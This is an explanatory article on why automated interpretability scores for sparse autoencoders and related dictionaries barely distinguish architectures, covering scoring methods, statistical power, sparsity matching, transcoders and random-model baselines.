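# Why automated interpretability scores barely separate one dictionary method from another

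## How is a dictionary given an interpretability score?

In automated interpretability, one language model describes what a component inside another language model responds to, and a language model then tests the description. Researchers apply it mostly to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate units, in the hope that people can understand each one. The average test result over many units is the SAE's interpretability score, which researchers use to compare designs. The designs differ on purpose, and some other measurements show large differences between them, but this score mostly does not. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, notes that the score "often struggles to differentiate between architectures". An SAE fitted to a language model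 with random weights, which has learned nothing, often scores nearly as well as one fitted to a trained model.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time works badly because most neurons respond to several quite different sorts of text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites the activation vector as a sum of a few directions picked from a much longer list, called a dictionary.

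The rewriting takes two steps. An encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W, adds a bias b, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU operation):

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each entry of h is a latent. The SAEs that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained on Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 latents, so h is about seven times as long as x, but most of its entries are zero on any given token. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by how active it is, and so produces an approximate copy of x:

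x̂ = Dh + c

The columns of the matrix D are the directions. Training adjusts W, D and the two biases to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first part of the training loss is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of all latent activity, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The columns of D keep a fixed length during training. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening every column to match, without making the latents any sparser. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with L0 values from about 50 to about 820.

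The ReLU architecture uses this loss unchanged. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, keeping k per token on average, so complicated tokens can have more active latents than simple ones. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside the large one and trains each to rebuild the activations on its own, which tends to put general latents in the smallest dictionary and specialised ones in the parts that only the larger dictionaries include.

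Most of this work aimed at a more accurate copy of the activations for a given L0, but a more accurate copy isn't necessarily easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1. It could in theory copy every activation perfectly, in effect by having a separate latent for each one, but it would explain nothing. Researchers therefore wanted a score that evaluates the latents themselves.

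### From activations to a score

Before the method was used on SAEs, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and score a short description of each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the vast majority of the descriptions scored badly, and just over 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8. Paulo and colleagues later rebuilt the pipeline for SAEs and made it cheap enough to run on millions of latents. SAEBench uses a version of their pipeline. Wang and colleagues ran that version on 90 SAEs and reported its counts in full.

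Researchers first run the language model over a large sample of text (2 million tokens in SAEBench), pass the activations through the SAE, and record where each latent is active and how strongly. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the latents fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. Nobody can describe a latent without examples, so SAEBench samples its 1,000 latents from those that do fire. The score therefore covers only the part of the dictionary that the chosen text activates.

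For each sampled latent, the pipeline cuts out short windows of text, 21 tokens long in the version that Wang and colleagues used. Twelve windows surround the latent's highest activations, seven are sampled with a preference for stronger activations, and ten come from random places. Fifteen windows from the first two groups go to the explainer, the language model that writes the description, with brackets around every token on which the latent exceeds 1% of its maximum. The explainer returns a phrase such as "time intervals and durations mentioned in the context of studies". Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 examples of 32 tokens, with the activation strengths printed after each.

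The test uses fourteen windows that the explainer has not seen: two of the strongest, two from the weighted draw and the ten random ones. The scorer, a language model, receives only the description and these windows, shuffled and without brackets. SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. The scorer lists the windows in which it predicts the latent will be active, or answers "none". A window counts as active if any token in it passes the 1% threshold. The latent's score is the share of the fourteen windows that the scorer got right, and the dictionary's score is the mean over the sampled latents.

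### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

One way to test a description of a latent is to ask which whole texts activate the latent, but papers that report an "interpretability score" may have used a different test.

Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the scorer reads the description and a text, then predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real strengths, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Simulation is demanding because the scorer has to find the right tokens and get their relative strengths right. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulation for 100,000 latents costs about $3,600 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing.

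They also had a principled reason for moving away from simulation. A latent is zero almost everywhere, so predicting only whether it is active captures most of its variation. The description ought therefore to work as a classifier that separates texts where the latent is active from texts where it is not. EleutherAI, the research group behind that paper, had made the point in a blog post a few months earlier, using a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" is too broad, because it covers many inactive cases as well as every active one. If the description mentions only "don't", it is too narrow and misses half the cases. EleutherAI argued that simulation is better at catching descriptions that are too narrow than ones that are too broad.

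In detection, the scorer answers yes or no to whether a whole text fits the latent's description. It doesn't have to locate the token that activates the latent, so the task is easier than simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. EleutherAI's version places the incorrect marks on randomly chosen tokens where the latent is inactive.

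The same description can score very differently on different tasks. Paulo and colleagues report a latent that their explainer described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A marked "is" is easy to judge in fuzzing, but in detection the scorer sees a whole sentence with no word marked, and nearly every sentence contains such a verb. A description about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the scorer had to work out which part of the address activated the latent. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and only 0.44 between detection and simulation.

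### One latent through detection

Suppose a latent is active on text about the pitch of sounds. Under SAEBench's procedure, the explainer would read fifteen windows of text about singers, tuning forks and out-of-tune guitars, and write an explanation such as "musical pitch and tuning".

The scorer then gets fourteen new windows. The latent is active in four, which describe a choir finding its note, a violin lesson, a piano tuner at work, and an engineer's complaint about the whine of a turbine. The scorer picks the first three but misses the turbine window, where the activation is weak. The other ten windows are random. Nine are about topics such as recipes and football, and the scorer correctly leaves them out. It wrongly picks the tenth, which comes from a concert review that never mentions pitch. With three hits and nine correct rejections, the scorer is right on twelve of fourteen windows,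 for a score of 0.857.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because a scorer that ignored the description and answered "none" every time would be right on all ten random windows and score 0.714. The useful part of the scale, on this mixture of texts, therefore runs from about 0.71 to 1, and each window changes a latent's score by 0.071.

Two other ways of scoring the answers avoid the free points. Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI used, averages the success rate on active texts (here 3 of 4) and the success rate on inactive texts (9 of 10). AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires a confidence for each text, not just a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen inactive one. Suppose the scorer gives the four active texts confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30, the concert review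 0.60, and the other nine inactive texts 0.20 or less. The active text has the higher confidence in 39 of the 40 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.975. The exception is the pair of the turbine text, at 0.30, and the concert review.

| Scorer's behaviour | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the description | 0.857 | 0.825 | 0.975 |
| Answers "none" every time | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

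The first row describes a single set of answers. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to know which column they come from, because SAEBench reports accuracy, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports detection and fuzzing as AUROC.

With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, chance accuracy is the same 0.5. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on 100 of each. Descriptions assigned at random had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, while real ones scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. The test clearly separates real descriptions from random ones, but it is harder to tell whether it can separate two dictionaries that both have real descriptions.

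### What it takes to tell two dictionaries apart

The relevant quantity is discriminative power, the gap between two dictionaries' mean scores divided by the noise in that gap:

discriminative power = |mean score of A − mean score of B| / standard error of the difference

Interpretability scores are noisy because each evaluation samples a limited number of latents and texts, and because language models do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose dictionary A scores 0.86 and dictionary B scores 0.85, and each score typically moves by 0.01 when somebody repeats the evaluation with another random seed. If the two errors are independent, the noise in the difference is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, so the gap divided by the noise is about 0.7. Chance often produces a gap that small. If A had scored 0.90, the ratio would have been about 3.5, and chance would be a poor explanation. A claim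 about architectures, rather than two particular dictionaries, also has to allow for the differences in score between dictionaries of the same architecture trained from different random seeds.

It is tempting to read "the score does not discriminate" as "the score is unreliable". Reliability means that the score repeats. Van der Ben and colleagues measure it latent by latent with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

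intraclass correlation = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

"Within a latent" refers to the variation when the same latent is retested under changed conditions. Values of 0.75 and above are called good, and values below 0.50 are called poor.

Suppose two dictionaries, A and B, each have 1,000 scored latents. In both, 700 latents have a clear pattern and score about 0.95, and 300 are muddled and score about 0.65, so both means are 0.86. The clear latents in A respond to ideas, such as legal liability or musical pitch, while those in B respond to single words. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to understand the language model. If we rerun the test on the same latents with fresh texts, and each latent's score moves by about 0.05, the means shift by about 0.002 and the intraclass correlation is 0.88, which is good. But the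 discriminative power is zero, because the gap between the dictionaries' means is zero. The intraclass correlation compares latents with other latents, so it can be high for any dictionary that contains a mixture of clear and muddled ones.

Scores that are too noisy to compare individual latents can still be precise enough to compare dictionaries. Suppose the lasting differences between latents have a standard deviation of 0.14, and a single latent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.20. The intraclass correlation is then 0.33, which is too poor to select individual latents reliably by score. But averaging over many latents reduces the error, provided their errors are independent. With 1,000 latents per dictionary, the noise in the difference between two means falls to about 0.011, so a gap of 0.05 is more than four times the noise.

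A separate question is whether a high score means that somebody has understood something about the model. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. This supports using the score as a stand-in for human opinion of a description, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the model. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. They tested whether a neuron fires on all the texts that fit its description and on no others, and whether it has a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions were far from faithful.

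OpenAI itself had raised part of this problem. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would score high in either case. A latent can also score low even though its effect is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. No simple description covers the texts that activate it, and its detection score was 0.6.

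Finally, a test is saturated when scores have no room left to rise. If the scorer gets all fourteen of a latent's windows right, that latent's score cannot improve, however much clearer the latent becomes. If most latents in two dictionaries have perfect scores, the two means will tie near 1. The practical ceiling may be lower, since a scorer that makes mistakes will fall short of 1 even with a perfect description. The published averages do not look saturated near 1. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. The dictionary of ideas and the dictionary of single words tied at 0.86 because the test gives a predictable word the same credit as a predictable idea. Saturation was not the cause, since either dictionary could have scored higher.

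## How close are the scores of different dictionary architectures?

The broadest comparison is SAEBench, in which Karvonen and colleagues varied only the dictionary. They trained seven architectures on the same 500 million tokens of text, in the same order, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Five of the architectures are described above. The other two are Gated, which changes the encoder to counter the way the sparsity penalty shrinks activations, and P-annealing, which changes the loss. Each architecture was trained at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640.

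The paper plots the interpretability scores but doesn't tabulate them, so it gives no number for the spread between architectures at a given L0. According to its text, Matryoshka comes first or close to first on five of the benchmark's eight measurements and ReLU trails the other architectures on five, but the interpretability score is in neither group.

The score does vary with the dictionary's size and sparsity. When Karvonen and colleagues averaged over dictionaries with L0 between 40 and 200, scores generally rose with width in every architecture. They found the same in Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs with up to a million latents. Dictionaries with a low L0 also tend to score higher. In the first release of the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues also found that the score rose throughout training on average, and that TopK needed fewer tokens than ReLU to reach a given score.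 A comparison that stopped training early could therefore favour TopK.

The source cited for the claim that the score often distinguishes poorly between architectures is an August 2024 update from Anthropic's interpretability team. Karvonen and colleagues summarise the update as finding that most SAE variants performed comparably to one another but better than the standard ReLU SAE. This finding is weaker than the claim suggests, because one architecture did worse than the others. Karvonen and colleagues also say that the method has had difficulty producing statistically significant differences, and they give the 2024 paper that introduced Gated SAEs as an example. A difference that isn't significant may be zero, or it may be real but too small to detect with the number of latents scored.

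Some of these ties may be correct. Researchers developed TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-annealing to reconstruct activations more accurately at a given L0, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the five are often hard to tell apart on the benchmark's other measurements too. If the five dictionaries contain much the same latents, a good score should rate them about equally.

This explanation fits Matryoshka less well, because Matryoshka leads by 30 to 40% on some of the other measurements. But those measure how a dictionary divides concepts among its latents, while the interpretability score is computed for one latent at a time. A dictionary could split one concept across twenty latents and still get a high score if each latent has a clear description.

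### Matching on sparsity or on loss

To compare architectures, researchers must choose what to hold equal between the dictionaries. They can match dictionaries by L0 or by how much each one worsens the language model's predictions. To measure the latter, they replace the model's real activations with the dictionary's copy, run the rest of the model, and record the increase in cross-entropy loss, which measures error in predicting the next token. A smaller increase means that the copy preserves more of the information the model uses to make predictions.

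The choice can decide the result, as Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found on GPT2-small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They compared ordinary SAEs with end-to-end SAEs, which had the same ReLU design but a different training goal. An end-to-end SAE is trained to keep the model's final predictions the same when its output replaces the activations at one layer, even if that output is not an accurate copy of them. The model might then reach the same predictions by a different route, so they trained a second version with an added penalty for changing the activations of later layers. They compared the scores of this second version with those of ordinary SAEs.

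They computed simulation scores for about 200 latents from each dictionary. GPT-4 Turbo described each latent from five of its strongest examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the description to predict the latent's activations on 20 strong examples. In the table, a positive difference means that the end-to-end SAE scored higher.

| Layer | Matched on | L0, ordinary SAE | L0, end-to-end SAE | Difference in mean score | 95% interval |
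|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 | 18.4 | 17.9 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8 | 36.8 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| 10 | L0 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| 2 | Loss | 73.5 | 36.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| 6 | Loss | 69.4 | 36.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| 10 | Loss | 162.7 | 70.2 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

At similar L0, the interpretability scores of end-to-end and ordinary SAEs don't detectably differ in any layer. At similar loss, the end-to-end SAE scores higher in layers 2 and 6. This is because an ordinary SAE needs about twice as many active latents to preserve the same amount of the model's performance, so matching on loss compares a sparse dictionary with a much less sparse one.

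Layer 6 shows this most clearly, because both rows use the same end-to-end SAE. Only the ordinary SAE changes, from an L0 of 43 to an L0 of 69, and the difference in score goes from −0.01 to 0.10. So the gap at layer 6 depends mostly on which ordinary SAE is used. At layer 10, both rows again use the same end-to-end SAE, and the L0 of the ordinary SAE more than doubles, yet the difference hardly changes. The effect of sparsity on the score evidently varies from layer to layer, so a fixed discount could not correct for it.

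Both ways of matching are valid, but they suit different purposes. Matching on L0 shows whether the latents are equally clear when the same number are active on each token. Matching on loss suits somebody who needs to preserve a certain share of the model's behaviour and wants the clearest latents available at that level. Only matching on loss credits an architecture for making better use of each latent. A paper that reports only one comparison can honestly describe the same architecture as either "no less interpretable" or "more interpretable" than another, depending on which comparison it reports.

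Even matching on L0 is only approximate. Researchers can set L0 directly only with TopK and its relatives, and Karvonen and colleagues note that other SAEs may miss their targets. Suppose that the score falls by 0.02 each time L0 doubles, whatever the architecture. A ReLU dictionary with a target L0 of 40 and an actual L0 of 60 would then score about 0.012 lower than a TopK dictionary with an L0 of 40, solely because of the difference in L0. Karvonen and colleagues also warn readers not to compare architectures using their averages by width, because the L0 values behind each average differ. They recommend training each architecture at several values of L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing whole curves.

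Dictionaries with the same number of latents can also differ in how many of them fire. Braun and colleagues gave every dictionary 46,080 latents, but in the loss-matched pair at layer 6, about 26,000 still fired in the ordinary SAE and about 15,000 in the end-to-end one. Scoring samples only latents that fire, so the two average scores describe quite different numbers of latents.

A change in training method can also look like a difference between architectures. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs did well on one of the other measurements. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their ReLU training, and in the next release ReLU SAEs did worst on that measurement. They believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents.

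### A more complex encoder

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) changed the encoder instead of the loss. They prove that the standard encoder, a single matrix followed by a simple threshold, cannot recover some sparse combinations of directions that a better method could. One alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with at least one hidden layer between the activations and the latents.

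O'Neill and Klindt tested a common objection to stronger encoders, that they may find latents that are harder to interpret. They trained an SAE and a version with an MLP encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. The two had similar sparsity, with L0 values of 39.6 and 40.2, and the MLP version reconstructed the layer's activations somewhat more accurately. GPT-4 described 200 latents from each, using each latent's ten strongest examples and the output words it makes more or less likely. A second instance of GPT-4 then used the descriptions to pick out the active examples from ten new ones per latent, five of which were active. The picks were scored by F1, which combines the share of picks that are right with the share of active examples found. O'Neill and Klindt judged the two sets of latents comparably interpretable.

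The comparison used only 200 latents from each dictionary and ten test examples per latent, so it could have missed a modest difference. The result also leaves open the other objection to strong encoders, that they may compute concepts the language model never uses. A description of such a concept could still predict the latent's activity well.

### Differences that the score does detect

The score easily separates SAE latents from cruder units. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAEs scored significantly higher than the language model's neurons, the individual entries of its activation vector, and its principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.

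The units in this comparison differ in sparsity as well as in kind. A principal component is non-zero on almost every token, so that baseline's L0 is close to 2,304, the length of Gemma-2-2B's activation vector. SAEs might beat it only because their latents are rarely active. But sparsity doesn't seem to fully explain SAEs' advantage over neurons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites an earlier finding that SAE latents score much better than neurons even when researchers count only the most active neurons in a layer.

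Their own paper has the clearest example of a gap between two kinds of sparse dictionary. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP block, which takes in a vector and puts out another. An SAE trained on the block's output learns to rebuild that output from itself. A transcoder receives the block's input and learns to predict its output, so its latents have to describe what the block does. Paulo and colleagues also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

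f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

Here x is the input to the MLP block, and the first term is an ordinary TopK dictionary. The matrix W_skip computes the linear part of the block's function, which Paulo and colleagues believe lets the latents learn the more important features.

The comparison covers SAEs and skip transcoders trained on four language models. The two dictionaries in each pair have the same number of latents and the same k, so they match on width and L0. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each latent and scored it on 50 active and 50 inactive examples. The table gives the percentage of examples that the scorer got right, averaged over 500 latents.

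| Model | k | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 80.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 81.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 79.6 |

Skip transcoders score highest in every row, by 4 to 15 points. Simulation scores also favor them, by 0.09 to 0.19, though Paulo and colleagues computed these on only 50 latents per dictionary. Matching dictionaries on L0 rather than loss is a concern for the end-to-end result but not for this one, because skip transcoders also do less damage to the language model's predictions in all five set-ups.

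Part of the transcoders' lead comes from weak activations. As the test examples move from strong activations to weak ones, descriptions of SAE latents lose more accuracy than descriptions of transcoder latents. Paulo and colleagues drew five active examples from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. SAEBench's four active windows are weighted towards strong activations, where the two kinds of dictionary differ less.

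The result has limited implications for architectures. SAEBench's seven architectures all decompose the same activations, but a transcoder reads a vector from before the MLP block and an SAE reads one from after it, so their latents might differ in clarity because of their inputs. Going from a plain transcoder to a skip transcoder is closer to an ordinary change of architecture. On Pythia-160M, this raised the fuzzing score by 1.0 point and the detection score by 2.2 points at k = 32, and by 3.2 and 3.6 points at k = 64. Paulo and colleagues describe the skip connection as having no effect on interpretability.

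### How large a difference has to be

In the same experiments, when Paulo and colleagues doubled k from 32 to 64 in their Pythia-160M SAEs, fuzzing scores fell by 2.8 points and detection scores by 3.0. Doubling L0 therefore changed the scores about as much as adding the skip connection did, and roughly a quarter as much as replacing the SAE with a skip transcoder.

Whether a gap of that size stands out depends on how much individual latents vary. In the 2024 tests of the scoring pipeline, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85, which for a bell-shaped distribution means a standard deviation of about 0.16. With 500 latents from each dictionary, the standard error of the difference is then

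0.16 × √(2/500) ≈ 0.010

or one percentage point. On that estimate, the four-point lead in Gemma-2-2B is about four times the noise from sampling latents, and the one-point gain from the skip connection could easily be chance. The estimate leaves out any variation between training runs, which matters for claims about architectures in general.

Braun and colleagues had fewer latents and a noisier task. Their intervals extend about 0.055 either side of the estimate, so the tie at layer 2 is compatible with the ordinary SAE being anywhere from 0.04 behind to 0.07 ahead. Their data rule out a large loss of interpretability at similar L0, which is what they set out to check, but they couldn't have detected a difference of 0.02 in either direction. A difference of 0.05 in simulation scores isn't equivalent to five points of accuracy in the transcoder results.

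The transcoder lead also shrinks from about 12 points in Pythia-160M to 4 in Gemma-2-2B at the same k. The Gemma dictionaries had four times as many latents and were trained on different text, so the cause is unclear. Gemma-2-2B is the main model in SAEBench, and if even switching to a transcoder adds only four points there, the difference between TopK and BatchTopK could well be a fraction of a point.

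### Equal averages with different contents

Two dictionaries with the same average score can contain different latents, even if they share an architecture. Braun and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then matched each latent with the one closest in direction in the other dictionary. Ordinary SAEs learned similar directions from both seeds, and so did end-to-end SAEs with the penalty on later layers. End-to-end SAEs without that penalty learned quite different directions each time, although their L0 and loss hardly changed. Many different sets of latents can evidently produce the same predictions, and L0 and loss can't be used to tell which set a training run has learned.

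At layer 10 in the same study, the ordinary and end-to-end SAEs tied on interpretability scores, whether they were matched on L0 or on loss. But when Braun and colleagues plotted the latents of both dictionaries on a two-dimensional map that places similar directions close together, one region held 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only two from the end-to-end one. Some of the 593 made sense individually. They had no obvious theme in common, but they all pointed away from the direction in which the layer's activations vary most.

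Braun and colleagues then tested whether the language model uses that direction. At every position after the first token, they replaced the activation's component along it with the component from an unrelated text. This barely changed the model's predictions, and it changed them less than the same replacement along any other of the 30 directions with the most variation. About 2% of the ordinary SAE's working latents therefore represented variation that hardly affects the model's predictions, compared with almost none of the end-to-end SAE's. This is a reason to prefer the end-to-end SAE for understanding the model's behaviour, but the two SAEs' scores differed by only 0.02 or 0.03, with an interval that included zero.

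## How well do dictionaries score when the model or the dictionary is random?

A tie between two architectures is hard to interpret because their dictionaries may contain similar latents. Researchers avoid this problem by using null models, in which they remove something that ought to matter, such as everything a language model learned in training, and score what remains. If removing it hardly changes the score, a high score is no evidence that it is present.

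One group of researchers fitted ordinary SAEs to language models with random weights, and another used a trained language model but made part of the SAE random.

### An ordinary dictionary on a random language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. They put an SAE at every layer of the smallest models and at every fourth layer of the largest.

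They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and token embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer).

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random | As trained |
| Randomised throughout | Random | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
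| Control | As trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

For the two randomised versions, Heap and colleagues replaced trained weights with random values from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. This kept the typical size of the weights but removed the structure produced by training. Step 0 is the model as Pythia's developers saved it before training began.

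The control was the only case in which no description was expected to predict the activations. The word "black" normally has the same embedding wherever it occurs, but the control gives it a different random vector each time, so the activations carry almost no information about the text.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and evaluated the descriptions by fuzzing and detection. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing gives 0.5. At every model size, the random versions scored far closer to the trained model than to the control. In the three smallest models (70, 160 and 410 million parameters), scores on both tasks fell from early to late layers, but they didn't fall overall in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, the trained version's fuzzing scores dropped in the later layers.

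Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because the SAEs grow with the model. Each latent in a larger SAE has to account for less of the input, so it can be more specific and easier to describe.

The paper shows its average scores only in plots, but it lists fuzzing scores for two randomly sampled latents per layer of Pythia-6.9B. The table gives these scores for the first five layers that had an SAE.

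| Layer | Trained | Randomised, embeddings kept | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.80, 0.93 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.95 | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.80, 0.96 | 0.83, 0.66 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.84, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.48, 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.67 | 0.47, 0.49 |

The average scores are 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the randomised one and 0.51 for the control. With ten latents per version, the standard error of the gap between the trained and randomised models is about 0.05, so these results are consistent with no gap or with one of 0.15. The gap between the randomised model and the control is more than seven times its standard error. Even with 100 latents per SAE, the number used for the plotted averages, a modest advantage for the trained model would be hard to detect.

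The latent that scored 0.97 at layer 16 of the randomised model fires on the word "record". The explainer accurately described it as a word for a document, a collection of data or an achievement. The control's descriptions are less specific. One at layer 28, which scored 0.44, reads "Punctuation marks, function words, and determiners", followed by a remark about grammatical structure, and could apply to nearly any sentence.

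### Changing the dictionary instead of the model

Measures of reconstruction gave similar results. The random versions generally resembled the trained model more than the control, whose activations were often much harder for an SAE to copy. The two randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than step 0 was, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the step-0 weights differ in size from the trained ones. They don't use the effect on next-token predictions to compare the versions, because a random model predicts badly whether or not the SAE's copy replaces its activations.

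The pattern also held when the SAE changed. On Pythia-160M, the versions ranked in the same order when the number of latents varied from 16 to 128 times the size of the activation vector and k was 16 or 32. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million for two of the models and got similar results, so too little training data doesn't explain the tie.

They then tried two dictionaries on Pythia-1B that ought to be bad. One had only twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries, 1/32 as many as the standard SAE. It used k = 4, so an eighth as many latents were active on each token. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately and did more damage to the model's predictions, but its interpretability scores were similar to those of standard SAEs on both trained and random models.

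This may be a less serious failure of the score than it looks, because two opposite effects could be cancelling out. Judging by the trends in SAEBench, the tiny dictionary should score lower because of its size and higher because of its sparsity. The score also doesn't measure how much of the activations a dictionary leaves out when only four latents are active per token.

The other bad dictionary was the standard size but was trained on only 1 million tokens. This time the score did fall below normal, slightly in the earliest layers and steeply in later ones. Scores in the early layers probably stayed high because activations near the input still closely follow the token embeddings, so even a crude SAE finds latents that respond to particular words. In later layers, the SAE has more to learn before its latents follow any pattern a person could describe.

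### Why a random model has describable latents

Heap and colleagues propose two causes. Random weights might preserve sparse structure already in the input, or they might add sparse structure of their own.

Both proposals rely on superposition, the idea that an activation vector can represent more features than it has entries if each feature has its own direction and only a few are present at once. In symbols,

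x = Dz

where z is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. An SAE tries to recover z and D from x. Now suppose that a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W:

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The output is still a sparse combination of directions with the same z, but the directions are now the columns of WD instead of the columns of D. Heap and colleagues also include a little random noise in x, and W transforms this noise too.

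For example, three features in two dimensions might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the third is present, with strength 5, then x = (3, 4). Let W have rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), chosen without regard to the features. Then Wx = (11, 1), which is 5 times (2.2, 0.2), the third feature's new direction. An SAE fitted to the outputs could learn that direction, and its latent would fire on the same texts as before.

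Text supplies a sparse z even when the embeddings are random. Each position holds exactly one token out of tens of thousands, so its embedding is the matrix of all embeddings multiplied by z, a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This would explain why latents can still be describable when a model's embeddings are randomized along with its other weights, and why the control, which has no fixed vector for each token, drops to chance.

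Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also tested a small network with a ReLU step between two random matrices. In their simplest case, with three sparse features in two dimensions, the plotted data form arms that correspond to the features. The arms remained after the data passed through the network, and fewer points lay between them, so the network might have sharpened the structure as well as preserved it.

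A larger simulation had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five present at a time. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the random network, then repeated this with Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread. They didn't know the true directions in the outputs, so they measured how sparse an SAE could be at a given accuracy and treated this as a sign of superposition. On the inputs, SAEs could be much sparser for the structured data than for the noise. On the outputs, this difference nearly disappeared, and the random network seemed to produce fairly sparse-looking outputs for any input. When they repeated the test with GloVe, a published set of word vectors, the random network again made both the word vectors and the matching noise easier to rebuild sparsely.

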